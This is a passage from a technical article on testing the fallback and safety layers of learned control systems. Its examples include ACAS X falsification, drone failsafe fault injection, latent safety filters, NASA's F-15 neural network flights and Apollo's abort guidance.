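R is a fixed bonus, and d is the smallest distance between the aircraft during the run. The penalty d guides the search before it has found any failure, because a near miss scores better than a wide one. Once the search has found failures, it ranks them by the sum of their log probabilities. Suppose the delivery vehicle can crash after one event with a probability of 1 in 1,000, or after three independent events with probabilities of 1 in 20 each. The sum is −6.9 for the single event and −9.0 for the three events, so the single event scores higher. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the search looks for the most likely way to fail.

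Lee and colleagues found a near collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft. In several of these, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilots took to respond, so one pilot began the advised climb from below the other aircraft. They found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters between three aircraft. In some of these, all three received conflicting coordination messages and the same instruction, so they closed in on each other without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem and were working on it. Lee and colleagues found no near collisions when they ran random simulations of two-aircraft encounters for the same computing time.

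A variant of the method runs two systems side by side and searches for encounters in which only one of them fails. Of 2,700 starting situations, 10 led to a near collision with ACAS X but not with TCAS, and 22 led to one with TCAS but not with ACAS X. Some of the 10 ACAS X failures occurred because ACAS X tends to alert later, which reduces unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. Lee and colleagues suggest making the same comparison for new versions of a system. A team could use it to look for situations in which a retrained controller crashes but its predecessor does not.

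### Why a find rate is not a failure rate

The 18% is the share of searches that succeeded, and each search had 2,000 attempts. Even without guidance, 86% of searches that long would find an event with a 1 in 1,000 chance per run. Lee and colleagues also cite a random simulation of nearly six million encounters, in which the near-collision probability was about 1.7 in 10,000 for a later version of ACAS X and 2.2 in 10,000 for TCAS. Unlike the 18%, those figures are estimated failure rates, although they too depend on the encounter model.

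The likelihood that the search assigns to a failure is not a failure rate. One near collision had a probability density of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸, but a density that small doesn't show that near collisions are rare. Any particular sequence of 50 coin tosses has a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁵, yet every set of 50 tosses produces one such sequence. A failure rate covers all the ways of failing, whereas the search returns only the most likely one it found. Densities are useful for ranking failures within one model, and engineers who want a rate can use the failures found to design an importance-sampling run.

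An unsuccessful search proves little, because Lee and colleagues could not tell whether near collisions were impossible in the other 82 encounters or the algorithm had missed them. The search can also find only failures that the simulator models. The simulated sensors had no noise, and every pilot followed each instruction perfectly after a fixed delay, so the search could not have found a near collision caused by a faulty altimeter or a pilot who ignored the advice.

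### Drone failsafes that cause crashes

Fault injection can test what a simulator's error model leaves out, including the code meant to handle faults. ArduPilot and PX4, two widely used open-source drone autopilots, contain failsafe routines that switch to a spare sensor, discard bad readings or fly the drone home. *Avis* (Taylor, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 215 reported bugs in the two programs. Mishandled sensor failures accounted for 20% of all the bugs but 40% of those that caused crashes.

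In one ArduPilot bug, the drone's inertial sensors, which measure its movement and orientation, failed at the end of a landing, less than two metres above the ground. The software detected the failure and started to fly the drone home using satellite navigation. This is sensible at normal altitude, but satellite altitude readings are too imprecise for a large change of height near the ground, and the drone crashed. If the software had finished the landing, the drone would probably have been safe. The designers had anticipated the sensor failure and the monitor detected it correctly, but nobody had planned for the fallback taking over so close to the ground.

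Testing every combination of sensor failures at every moment of a flight is impractical. A drone with seven sensors has 127 such combinations, so if its software reads the sensors 1,000 times a second, there are about 127,000 possible faults to inject for each second of flight. Taylor and colleagues reasoned that disabling the same sensor at two moments of level flight usually has the same effect, whereas disabling it just as the drone starts to land exercises different code. Their test program, Avis, therefore concentrates on changes of flight mode, such as from take-off to cruising. It runs nearly unmodified autopilot software in a simulator, disables one or more sensors and checks whether the drone gets into danger.

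Avis found 10 previously unknown bugs, two of which the developers had confirmed when the paper came out. Taylor and colleagues also put five known bugs back into the code. Avis found all five, while a rival method that used statistics from past failures found none. Avis found 2.4 times as many unsafe conditions per simulation as this rival, but that figure compares search methods and doesn't indicate how often a drone in service will crash.

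The injected faults were the easiest kind to handle. Each sensor stopped completely, reported that it had failed and stayed off, and the weather was always calm. A sensor that keeps sending plausible but wrong readings, like the dirty lidar, would be a harder test. Faults can also affect the processor that runs the failsafe, and *Glitch in the Sky* (2026) warns that a disturbance to the processor's power supply could make PX4 skip a failsafe check.

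### Hazard analysis as a source of faults

Avis needed a list of sensors to disable, but it could not have discovered a fault in a signal that its designers had not thought to disturb. Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a structured way to find more candidates. Analysts draw a diagram of every controller and every signal, then ask four questions about each command. For the delivery vehicle's brake command, the answers might be:

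| Question | Possible answer | Fault to inject |
|---|---|---|
| Could it be missing when needed? | Dirt on the lidar window hides a van | Delete the van from the lidar data |
| Could it be given when it is harmful? | Steam looks like a wall, with a cyclist behind | Add a false wall to the lidar data |
| Could it come too early or too late? | The speed arrives in the wrong units | Divide the speed reading by 3.6 |
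| Could it stop too soon or last too long? | The wheels lock on ice and read zero speed, so the software releases the brake | Set the wheel speed to zero during a stop |

A list of broken parts can miss a fault like locked wheels, because the speed sensor correctly reports that the wheels aren't turning.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to a planned flight test. A neural network would fly one aircraft into formation with another, while a safety filter prevented collisions and kept the aircraft inside the test area. A separate monitor would hand control to a safety pilot if the aircraft left a restricted range of speeds, angles and loads. The analysis started with five kinds of loss, such as injury or damage to the aircraft, and six hazards that could lead to them. It then listed 14 scenarios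 that could cause those hazards, including a GPS dropout, a lost data link, a loss of sensing and a flight through the other aircraft's jet wash.

A GPS dropout is an especially useful fault to inject here. In the control diagram, the network, the safety filter and the separate monitor all receive the same position reports, so one bad report could give all three the wrong position. The safety pilot also receives those reports but can check the aircraft's position by looking out of the window.

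The analysis also found a hazard that can arise without any part failing. The crew may have to enter new boundaries for the test area during the flight, and could enter one so close that the aircraft can't avoid crossing it. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues therefore required the system to check new boundaries before passing them to the filter. Testers could enter such a boundary on purpose to see whether the system rejects it.

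Another requirement covers failure of the filter itself. If the filter can't correct an unsafe command, it must send an error signal, which automatically gives control to the safety pilot. Engineers can test this by crashing the filter's software. But if the filter calculates a wrong command without detecting an error, it sends no signal, and the safety pilot must notice the problem. An operational aircraft with nobody on board would need another way to handle this failure.

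STPA does not produce probabilities, and the study left designers to set acceptable rates of missed and unneeded interventions later. STPA can suggest faults to inject, but engineers still have to decide which ones to include in a full test campaign.

### Safety filters that are themselves learned

The monitors described so far apply hand-written rules to measured quantities such as distance and speed. A robot that plans from camera images may have no such measurements of the obstacles around it, so engineers sometimes train the monitor too. The robot often has a world model, a neural network that compresses each image into a list of numbers, called a latent, and predicts how the latent will change. The trained monitor uses the latent to assess whether a proposed action is safe.

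Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, built several such filters for a simulated ball that had to cross a U-shaped maze. The planner knew the ball's position and speed, but a block placed at random in the maze appeared only in the camera image. The backup was a brake. They trained and calibrated each filter as follows:

1. They recorded 3,000 runs of random actions. They labelled an action a hazard if the ball touched a wall or the block during the action or the braking that followed.
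2. They trained a classifier, a small network that gives each combination of latent and action a danger score.
3. They scored 598 hazards that they had kept out of the training data, and set the threshold at the 11th-lowest score.
4. In use, the filter refuses any action that scores at or above the threshold, and the ball brakes instead.

Step 3 is called conformal calibration. If a new hazard comes from the same distribution as the 598, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. The chance that it falls below the 11th-lowest is therefore at most 11/599, or 1.8%, which meets the target of 2%. This bound holds even for a poor classifier, but meeting the target with one usually means refusing more safe actions.

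Mootz and colleagues compared three ways to provide the latent. One filter used the planner's existing latent, another used a latent from a world model trained to predict the safety labels as well, and the last had a separate encoder trained only on those labels. At the 2% target, the results were:

| | Planner's latent | Jointly trained latent | Separate safety latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
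| Hazards caused by the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

All three filters roughly met the target, but the first accepted about one in seven of the hazards that the block caused. The overall figure didn't show this because walls caused most of the hazards. To check whether each filter could detect the block, Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and a hazard in the other. The filter on the planner's latent treated both scenes alike in every pair. The separate encoder's filter made the right decision in both scenes in 86% of pairs. The images showed the block, but the planner's encoder had discarded that information. A second encoder can recover such information only if the camera recorded it.

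Lost information also makes a filter refuse safe actions, because a filter that can't distinguish a safe action from a hazardous one has to refuse both. Mootz and colleagues grouped the training data by similar latents and actions, and measured the share of safe actions that were in a group with at least one hazard. This share, which they call the overlap, was 96–97% for the planner's latent, 94–96% for the jointly trained one and 44–46% for the separate one. The trained filters refused far fewer safe actions than the overlap would suggest, because they could distinguish between actions within a group and were allowed to miss 2% of hazards. The overlap also depends on group size, so it is better for comparing latents than for predicting how many safe actions a filter will refuse.

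A stricter target for missed hazards makes the filters refuse more safe actions. When Mootz and colleagues lowered the permitted rate from 2% to 0.2%, the filter on the planner's latent refused 67% of safe actions and the one on the separate latent refused 28%. At a target of 20%, all three refused about 4%. Better information doesn't guarantee fewer refusals. At the 2% target, a classifier given the exact position of the block still refused 26% of safe actions, more than the filter with the separate encoder.

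Refusals also kept the planner from reaching goals. Without any filter, it reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 48% of all runs ended in contact with a wall or the block. With the separate encoder's filter, contacts fell to 7% and the planner reached just as many goals. The other two filters allowed even fewer contacts, mostly because they stopped the ball before it got far. These comparisons come from 150 runs in a single simulated maze, and the separate encoder's filter used a different classifier here from the one in the table's first three rows.

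The 2% guarantee doesn't strictly apply to these planner runs. Mootz and colleagues calibrated the filters on random actions, but a planner selects actions to meet a goal, so it may propose a different mix of hazards. Retraining the planner could change that mix again.

Unfamiliar inputs weaken the guarantee further. Mootz and colleagues cite Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) as finding that robots can act unsafely when they rely on a world model's predictions outside its training data, and that a learned filter can approve an action that leads to failure. If a delivery robot's filter was developed without data on trenches, the encoder may discard a trench just as the planner's encoder discarded the block, and calibration on thousands of parked vans would not bound how often the filter lets the robot drive into one.

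## Hardware and flight tests of learned controllers with backups

Tests on real machines include physical effects that engineers may have left out of a simulator, such as sensor noise, computing delays and bending metal. But the tests are expensive and can injure people, so testers keep the faults mild and have a person or a second safety system ready to step in. These precautions limit what testers can learn about a fallback layer.

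### Neural networks on NASA's F-15

In 2006, NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with neural networks that learned during the flight and helped the pilot control the aircraft after a simulated failure. According to *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, the networks compared the aircraft's response with the desired one and adjusted the roll, pitch and yaw commands to reduce the difference. They received no information about what had failed.

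The networks ran on a single research computer with no spare. The aircraft's conventional control laws ran on four redundant channels and took over if a monitor or the pilot disengaged the research system.

The testers used software to create two kinds of failure. One affected the canards, small surfaces ahead of the wings that normally move with the angle of attack (the wing's angle to the oncoming air) to keep this aircraft stable. The software multiplied their normal response by factors from 0.8 down to −0.5, and negative factors reversed their movement. The other failure froze the left stabilator, one of two horizontal tail surfaces that control pitch and help control roll. The software held it at its trim position, where it sits in steady flight, or 2 or 4 degrees away. With one stabilator frozen, a pitch command has half its usual effect and also rolls the aircraft.

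### The limits that triggered disengagement

One monitor compared the aircraft's state with fixed limits. Larson, Burken and colleagues, in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, list two sets, from which the pilot chose. They include:

| Quantity | Narrow limits | Wide limits |
|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack | −4° to 12° | −4° to 12° |
| Bank angle | ±90° | ±180° |
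| Roll rate | ±75° per second | ±300° per second |
| Vertical acceleration | −1 to 2.1 g | −2 to 5 g |
| Sideways acceleration | ±0.5 g | ±1 g |
| Altitude | 15,000 to 35,000 feet | 15,000 to 35,000 feet |

Crossing any limit returned control to the conventional laws, but this came too late for a hardover, the fault that most worried the engineers. In a hardover, a wrong network command moves a control surface rapidly and holds it there. In a simulated pitch hardover, the monitor disengaged the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a simulated roll hardover, the sideways acceleration never reached its limit, so the monitor didn't disengage the network. The pilots had asked for changes of no more than 2 g vertically and 0.5 g sideways during any disengagement.

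Larson and colleagues therefore added a floating limiter, which watches the network's commands instead of waiting for the aircraft to respond:

1. The limiter places a window around the current command. Inside the window, the command can change at any speed.
2. The window slowly re-centres on the command, so the network can still build up a large, steady correction for a damaged aircraft.
3. If the command pushes against the edge of the window, the limiter slows it to the window's own speed, tells the network to stop learning and starts a timer.
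4. If the command is still at the edge after 0.1 seconds in pitch, or 0.25 seconds in roll or yaw, the conventional laws take over. A command outside a wider, fixed range triggers the takeover at once.

The floating limiter reduced the peak in the simulated pitch hardover to about 2.3 g. Larson and colleagues then tested it by fault injection. They repeated a simulated manoeuvre, inserting the hardover half a second later in each run, so a 20-second manoeuvre gave 40 runs. In one case with a canard failure already present, the aircraft peaked at about 2.5 g with the limiter and 11 g without it, which would have put more than twice the design load on the front fuselage.

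The engineers had also tried to use a model of the structural loads as an onboard monitor, but it needed more memory than the flight control processor had. Bomben and colleagues concluded that it would have been too inaccurate anyway, because they had to adjust its limits after flights. Instead, the team restricted the manoeuvres and engineers in the control room watched the predicted loads, so part of the fallback layer was on the ground.

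### A monitor prepared for each failure

The floating limiter needed different windows before and after a failure, which is a difficulty for unmodelled faults. A healthy aircraft needs only small corrections, so the window should be tight before a failure. Afterwards the network may need to make large corrections quickly, and a tight window would disengage it when it could help. Larson and colleagues gave the limiter separate settings for the healthy aircraft, a three-second transition after the failure, and the time after that. They tuned the window's speed separately for each axis and for the type and size of the failure.

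This worked because the testers chose the failure and signalled to the system when it began. In an unexpected failure, the limiter would have received no signal, and if it had kept its tight setting, it might well have handed the damaged aircraft to the conventional laws before the network could adapt. Even with the tuned settings, the limiter sometimes disengaged the network almost immediately in simulations of the largest failures. Larson and colleagues avoided this by replaying stick movements recorded from human pilots who had compensated for the failure.

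The backup also limited which failures NASA could test. Bomben and colleagues ruled out larger stabilator failures because a sudden return to "the baseline aircraft" would have jolted the aircraft too much. In their test sequence, the baseline aircraft had no failure, so disengaging the network apparently removed the simulated failure too. If so, the conventional laws always took over a healthy aircraft, whereas on a damaged one the stabilator would still be stuck after the switch. The published ratings don't cover the conventional laws with a failure present, so they provide no evidence of how well the backup would control a damaged aircraft.

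### What the flights measured

Two pilots rated the aircraft on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 for the best handling to 10 for the worst. They held formation beside another aircraft and tracked a turning target through a gun sight at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75. For each failure, they compared how the research controller performed with its networks off and with them on. The published ratings come from eight flights, and a pilot usually rated each combination only once.

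The networks helped most with the canard failure. When the canards moved the wrong way in formation flight, the networks restored Pilot A's ratings to those for the healthy aircraft. Pilot B's rating for precise tracking improved from 4 to 2, but his rating for getting back into position worsened from 3 to 4.

With the stabilator frozen at trim, the first version of the networks did more harm than good. Pilot B rated precise formation flying at 4 without the networks, and at 4 for pitch and a worse 7 for roll with them. The networks also made the aircraft prone to pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft's response and keep it rocking. Pilot A noticed an improvement as the networks adapted, but only after about 30 seconds, which is a long time after real damage. Even then, the tendency to oscillate only returned to its level without the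 networks.

In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues trace the problem partly to an input that closely followed the error signal the networks were learning from, so the corresponding weights tended to grow in one direction. The growing weights made the controller react more strongly. A delay of 50 to 60 milliseconds between the research computer and the flight computers turned those reactions into oscillations, which made the weights grow faster. The design had a Lyapunov proof that the error and the weights would stay bounded, but a bounded error can still make an aircraft unpleasant or dangerous to fly.

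For a later series of flights, the team removed the troublesome input, slowed learning during aggressive manoeuvres and made the weights shrink over time. With the stabilator frozen at trim, the results were:

| | No network | First version | Redesigned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating for precise formation flying | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Largest roll-rate error in banking manoeuvres | 14° per second | About the same or worse | 7° per second |

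The roll-rate error is stronger evidence than the pilot ratings, which Burken and colleagues caution are too few to be definitive. Without the networks, Pilot A rated the same failure at 5 on one flight and 3 on the next. This two-point difference is as large as the gap between the first and redesigned versions.

### Differences between the F-15 and its simulator

The canard failure was milder in flight than in simulation, so the networks had less to correct and their benefit was smaller than predicted. Overestimating a fault's severity is safe for the crew, but it meant the flights tested an easier fault than the engineers had intended.

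With the stabilator frozen, the aircraft's pitching motion died away somewhat more slowly in flight than in simulation. Its damping ratio, which is lower when the motion lasts longer, was 0.43 in flight, compared with 0.50 and 0.52 when the two pilots flew the simulator and 0.72 in an automated simulation.

Larson and colleagues report a very good match between flight and simulation for the redesigned networks. They fed the pilot's recorded stick and pedal movements into the simulator and compared the resulting motion with the flight. This is a fair test of the aircraft model, but the recorded inputs don't change in response to the simulated aircraft. An oscillation caused by pilot and aircraft responding to each other could develop differently if a person flew the simulator.

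The pilots' learning also affected the results. NASA introduced each failure mildly at first and then more severely, so the pilots had practised before they rated the worst cases. Bomben and colleagues suggest using guest pilots who have not flown the milder versions. They also report that the controller needed much tuning, often in the piloted simulator, and admit that this "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure".

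The floating limiter did not disengage the networks in normal flying, but it did in "a few instances" of aggressive flying. Bomben and colleagues don't give the number or report whether the aircraft was in any danger, so these may all have been unneeded takeovers. The pilots also disengaged the system deliberately during turns and rolls to check the handover, and every transition was mild. The one real fault was a control channel that failed in flight, and the crew ended the mission before they could test that day's stabilator failure with the networks on.

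### Spacecraft policies on laboratory drones

Unlike the F-15's networks, which were added to a conventional controller, a neural network had full control of the task in tests at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024), Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues trained networks in simulation to fly a small spacecraft around another and view 99 points on its surface. A barrier filter, which was not used in training, adjusted the commands to keep the spacecraft at least 10 metres from its target (measured between their centres), within 1,000 metres of it, and below a set of speed limits.

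Testing in orbit would have been expensive and risky, so quadrotor drones copied the spacecraft's motion inside a cage. In most experiments, one metre in the laboratory represented 65 metres in space. A separate safety filter, based on the drones' own flight dynamics, kept them from hitting the walls.

The researchers first ran six experiments in which the network and the barrier filter received only the simulated spacecraft's position. The drone followed the simulated path but did not affect it. In one experiment, a conventional controller deliberately steered towards the target. The filter kept the simulated spacecraft 10 metres away, but the drone strayed across the boundary because the filter had no information about its real position. In another, the filter often slowed the spacecraft to enforce the speed limits. The network then missed some inspection points but used less fuel.

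Three experiments were then repeated with the drone's measured position fed back to the controllers. The results were:

| Controller | Barrier filter | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Learned network | Off | The drone drifted towards the wall, and the laboratory's filter intervened |
| Conventional controller aimed at the target | On | The spacecraft crossed the 10-metre boundary, then stayed close to it |
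| Learned network | On | The drone drifted towards the wall, and the laboratory's filter intervened |

Dunlap and colleagues conclude that the network and the filter were robust to real disturbances, and that minor improvements to the filter would assure safety in every scenario. This seems generous, because with real measurements in the loop, every experiment either broke a safety limit or needed a second fallback layer. The filter did stop the conventional controller from driving the spacecraft into its target, but it let the spacecraft cross the boundary, which its mathematical guarantee had ruled out. Dunlap and colleagues point out that a version of the filter that allows for disturbances might have prevented this.

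The laboratory setup caused some of the difficulty. At a scale of 65 to 1, an error of one centimetre in the drone's position corresponded to 65 centimetres for the spacecraft. The networks also made decisions 25 to 50 times as often as in training. A real spacecraft would have different sensors and no air to disturb it, so the size of these errors doesn't predict how the networks would perform in orbit.

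The wall is nevertheless a good example of a part of the environment that the main safety analysis left out. The barrier filter allowed the spacecraft to fly up to 1,000 metres from its target, but the drone came close to the wall when the spacecraft was only about 70 metres away. The barrier filter had no rule about the wall and could not have prevented a collision, but the laboratory's filter could have, because its designers had considered the room as well as the mission.

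Only one of the three experiments with real measurements combined a learned network with the barrier filter. Dunlap and colleagues report one flight per experiment, all from the same starting position, so the results can't show how often the combination would fail.

### Two quadrotors on a collision course

The spacecraft filter did not account for disturbances. In *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs*, Llanes, Abate and Coogan designed their filter to account for them and tested it on two 700-gram quadrotors. The main controller was hand-written and deliberately unsafe, sending both drones to the same point, so the test evaluates only the fallback layer.

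The backup controller moves the drones as if springs and friction connected them, bringing them to rest one metre apart horizontally and one metre apart vertically. In each cycle, the filter works as follows:

1. It predicts a range of states that the drones could reach over the next second under backup control, given every disturbance within set bounds.
2. It looks for a moment when this whole range lies inside a small region that the researchers had already checked to be safe under backup control.
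3. It changes the main controller's command as little as necessary to keep such a moment available.
4. If no command meets the requirement, the backup controller takes over.

The calculation usually took 2.5 to 3 milliseconds on a small computer carried by the drone, well within the 10 milliseconds available at 100 cycles per second. In the flight Llanes and colleagues describe, the unsafe command began after 6.1 seconds. The filter soon started to change it, and the drones stayed safely apart. The backup in this design is mainly used to show that a safe way out still exists, so it doesn't have to take control.

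The disturbances were meant to represent unmodelled dynamics, such as effects missing from the simplified model of flight in a vertical plane, but their bounds were extremely small. The horizontal disturbance could be at most 0.0000005 metres per second squared, which would move a drone 0.00025 millimetres in one second. A one-degree error in the drone's estimate of its roll angle would change its predicted horizontal acceleration by about 0.17 metres per second squared, more than 300,000 times the bound.

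The real flight almost certainly exceeded these bounds, so the proof probably didn't apply to it. The drones stayed apart anyway, most likely because the filter measured their positions 100 times a second and could correct small errors. This is encouraging for the design, but the evidence is one flight, not the proof. To test the allowance for disturbances, the researchers would have needed to measure the real disturbances, widen the bounds to cover them and check whether the filter could still find safe commands.

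### Deliberately poor training at Collins Aerospace

In demonstrations by Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment company, the learned component itself was the injected fault. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a neural network that steers an aircraft along a runway or taxiway, using camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line. The backup slows or stops the aircraft but doesn't steer it. Slowing down gives the network and the monitors more time to improve their estimates.

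One monitor estimates the distance from the centre line using satellite navigation, another looks for the line with conventional image processing, and a third uses inertial sensors. The system uses the estimate with the highest confidence. A fourth monitor checks whether the network's input images resemble its training data, to help determine when to resume normal speed.

To provoke failures, the team trained one network only on morning images and tested it at 4 p.m., and trained another only on afternoon images and tested it at noon. In both cases, the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. This is a realistic way to produce a bad controller because the errors come from training, as they might in service, rather than from a tester overwriting the output with an arbitrary command. Cofer doesn't report how many runs there were or how often the monitors intervened unnecessarily, and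 doesn't report any test on a real aircraft.

The three monitors use different methods but share information. The image-processing monitor corrects the position used by the satellite monitor, and the inertial monitor starts from the best estimate of the other two. If faded paint or a bright crack makes the image-processing monitor follow the wrong line, the error could spread to all three. Testing with a network trained at the wrong time of day doesn't cover this case, because the fault is in the network and the monitors' data remain good.

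Collins and Boeing later applied a similar design to collision avoidance in the air. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a system in which a neural network and a conventional backup planner each propose a route around another aircraft. A monitor predicts where the routes lead and selects one. The demonstrations included encounters from various directions, a moving storm and an intentionally defective network. The presentation identifies a test aircraft and a second aircraft that played the intruder, but it doesn't specify which cases they flew, how many encounters there were or how often the backup took over.

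The system gets the intruder's position from ADS-B, a signal in which aircraft broadcast their own location. A wrong or missing broadcast could mislead the whole system, however good the backup planner is. A defective network is easier for the monitor to handle, because the monitor can still compare the proposed route with a correct position.

Analysis with a verification tool also found a defect that nobody had planted. The tool confirmed that the network always turned away from a dangerously close intruder flying in the same direction, but found that it did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. A test flight would have revealed this only if it had included that encounter, and the backup would then have had to respond to a failure the testers had not planned.

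### What a safety pilot changes

A pilot who can take over makes a flight test safer, but if the pilot acts before the automatic safety system, the test doesn't show what that system would have done. Ancel (2024) describes NASA flight tests of a safety system that runs independently of a drone's unassured autopilot and can start an emergency response either automatically or through the pilot. Researchers should count these two kinds of intervention separately when they report such tests.

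Suppose testers record 20 demands without an accident. If the demands were independent and the fallback layer handled all of them alone, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be about 14%. If the pilot took over early in 8 of them, only 12 successes would remain, and the bound would rise to 22%. Even 22% may be too low, because pilots tend to step in when a situation looks bad, so those 8 demands were probably among the hardest. If the fallback layer would have failed in all 8, its true record would be 12 successes in 20.

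Pilots can also make the learned controller look better without taking over. On the F-15, they flew with the networks active and compensated for some effects of a frozen stabilator. Their ratings cover the combined performance of the pilot, networks and conventional feedback, so they can't show how the networks would control an aircraft with nobody on board.

### How many demands were real

For most of these tests, the fault was planned, and the unplanned events were more informative about unmodelled faults:

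| Test | Faults chosen in advance | Unplanned events |
|---|---|---|
| NASA F-15 | Wrong canard movement, frozen stabilator | A few disengagements of unknown necessity, one control-channel failure |
| Spacecraft policies on drones | Controller aimed at the target | Two interventions near the laboratory wall |
| Two quadrotors | Both drones sent to the same point | None reported |
| Collins taxiing | Networks trained at the wrong time of day | None reported |
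| Collins collision avoidance | Defective network | None reported in flight |

The two interventions near the wall are the only clear cases in which a real machine needed a fallback that the testers had not meant to trigger. Both succeeded, but if they were independent and representative of future demands, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate would still be 78%. They were not really independent, since both involved the same kind of network flying from the same starting point towards the same wall.

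Planned faults can still show that a handover is smooth or that a monitor reacts in time. But preparing for a fault changes the system being tested. NASA's engineers adjusted the networks and the floating limiter for the failures they planned to test in flight, and the pilots practised with milder versions. The control-channel failure was the only unplanned fault in these flights, and the crew responded by returning to base.

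## Spaceflight forecasts compared with what happened

Unlike the F-15's crew, who could end a mission and fly home on the conventional controls, astronauts descending to the Moon still had to climb back into orbit after a guidance failure and find the spacecraft that would take them to Earth. NASA gave the lunar module a second guidance system for this purpose, forecast its accuracy, and later published the forecast with the results of three flights. Neither guidance system involved learning, but the record allows a direct comparison between the forecast and what happened.

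### The lunar module's abort guidance system

*Apollo Experience Report* (Kurten, 1975) describes the abort guidance system, a backup that had to be able to return the crew to the orbiting command module from any point in the powered descent, from the lunar surface or during the climb to orbit. It consisted of a sensor box, a computer with 4,096 words of memory, and a small keyboard with a numerical display. Three gyros measured rotation, and three accelerometers measured changes in speed. These sensors were fixed directly to the vehicle's frame, whereas the primary system's sat on a platform that gimbals held at a fixed orientation. The backup's computer recalculated the vehicle's orientation 50 times a second. This design was new, but it was immune to gimbal lock, in which two gimbal axes line up and the platform can lose its reference.

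Humans did most of the monitoring and switching. During the descent, the backup navigated in parallel while the crew compared its readings with the primary system's. If the primary failed, they could turn a switch to transfer control to the backup and press the abort button.

NASA originally wanted a much simpler backup that would turn the vehicle through a stored sequence of angles and cut the engine at a set speed, without navigating. In 1964, NASA decided that the lander had to be able to reach the command module without outside information, so the backup became a full guidance system. About a year into the programme, only 20 memory locations were still free. Kurten concludes that NASA had not fully appreciated how much work and training a second, different system would require of the crew. He advises future designers to consider putting the redundancy inside the primary system, which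 would make training easier but give up some protection against design errors that disable both systems.

A successful abort had to reach an orbit whose lowest point was at least 9,144 metres (30,000 feet) above the Moon, with enough fuel left for the rendezvous. The lander grew heavier during development, so the fuel left after reaching orbit could change its speed by only 106 metres per second, down from 155. The backup therefore had to become more accurate to keep the same safety margin.

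### Four error models

The capability estimate used measurements from 18 units over two years. Engineers turned these measurements into four error models, each a table of 12 error sources such as gyro drift, accelerometer bias and sensor misalignment. Most entries give an allowance of three standard deviations, which an error should exceed only about 0.3% of the time.

The models differ mainly in when the gyros were last calibrated. Every gyro has a bias, a slow rotation that it registers even when the vehicle is still. The computer subtracts the last measured bias, so only the change since that measurement causes an error. For the gyro on the vehicle's X axis, the allowances were:

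| Last gyro calibration | Abort from | Three-sigma drift allowance |
|---|---|---|
| In flight | End of hover | 0.52° per hour |
| On the launch pad | End of hover | 0.70° per hour |
| On the lunar surface | Lunar surface | 0.43° per hour |

The fourth model has the same gyro drift allowances as the launch-pad model but smaller accelerometer errors. The models allow 18 days between calibration and abort if the calibration was done on the launch pad, and three days if it was done in flight or on the Moon.

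Engineers at first missed at least one important error source. The original specification had no separate limit on scale-factor asymmetry, a difference in a gyro's sensitivity between clockwise and anticlockwise rotation. If a vehicle rocks back and forth, the errors in the two directions don't cancel, and the gyro registers a false steady rotation. Kurten calculates that the asymmetry allowed by the original specification could produce a drift of 0.65° per hour when the vehicle rocked at one degree per second. This is almost the whole launch-pad allowance. Engineers traced the problem to electrical noise, changed the circuits, and judged two existing units unfit for flight.

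Another fault, a sticking accelerometer, could not have been represented by a drift or bias figure. Early in the programme, engineers replaced the accelerometer in the approved design with a smaller, lighter one. Contamination could make the replacement's moving part stick to a metal plate while the unit was off, and the part might stay stuck when the crew turned the unit on. Of 26 accelerometers tested, 15 showed some stickiness. Cleaning didn't solve the problem, so NASA switched to a third model.

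### A simulated abort as an acceptance test

Engineers analysed the backup's expected performance twice before each launch. They ran Monte Carlo simulations five months before launch, with one error model based on the specification and another based on the capability estimate. They repeated the analysis five weeks before launch with an error model based on measurements of the sensor box that would fly.

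The earlier simulations covered the most demanding cases and always included an abort from hover, just above the surface. By then, the backup would have been navigating with its own sensors since shortly before the descent, apart from an altitude correction the crew typed in. It would still have to guide the whole climb. Software verification also included a Monte Carlo analysis of 600 runs. Kurten doesn't report how many met the requirements, but even 600 successes would only put an upper bound of about 0.5% on the failure probability.

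The simulated abort also helped to decide which sensor boxes could fly. After a bench calibration, engineers applied three tests:

1. They compared each measured error with its specification limit.
2. They predicted how stable the biases would be after the later calibrations on the pad, in flight or on the Moon.
3. They simulated an abort from hover with the unit's measured errors and checked its fuel use and the lowest point of its orbit.

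A unit that failed the first test could still be acceptable if it passed the third. This is reasonable, because one large error may do little harm if the others are small. But the decision then depends on the simulation, and any fault missing from the simulation won't count against the unit.

Engineers also struggled to keep the simulated mission up to date. Flight plans changed constantly, and every change to the acceptance criteria required a change to the contract. Kurten recommends choosing one worst-case mission for hardware evaluation and leaving it fixed, even though it will no longer match the real flight plan.

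### Gyro drift on Apollo 9 and Apollo 11

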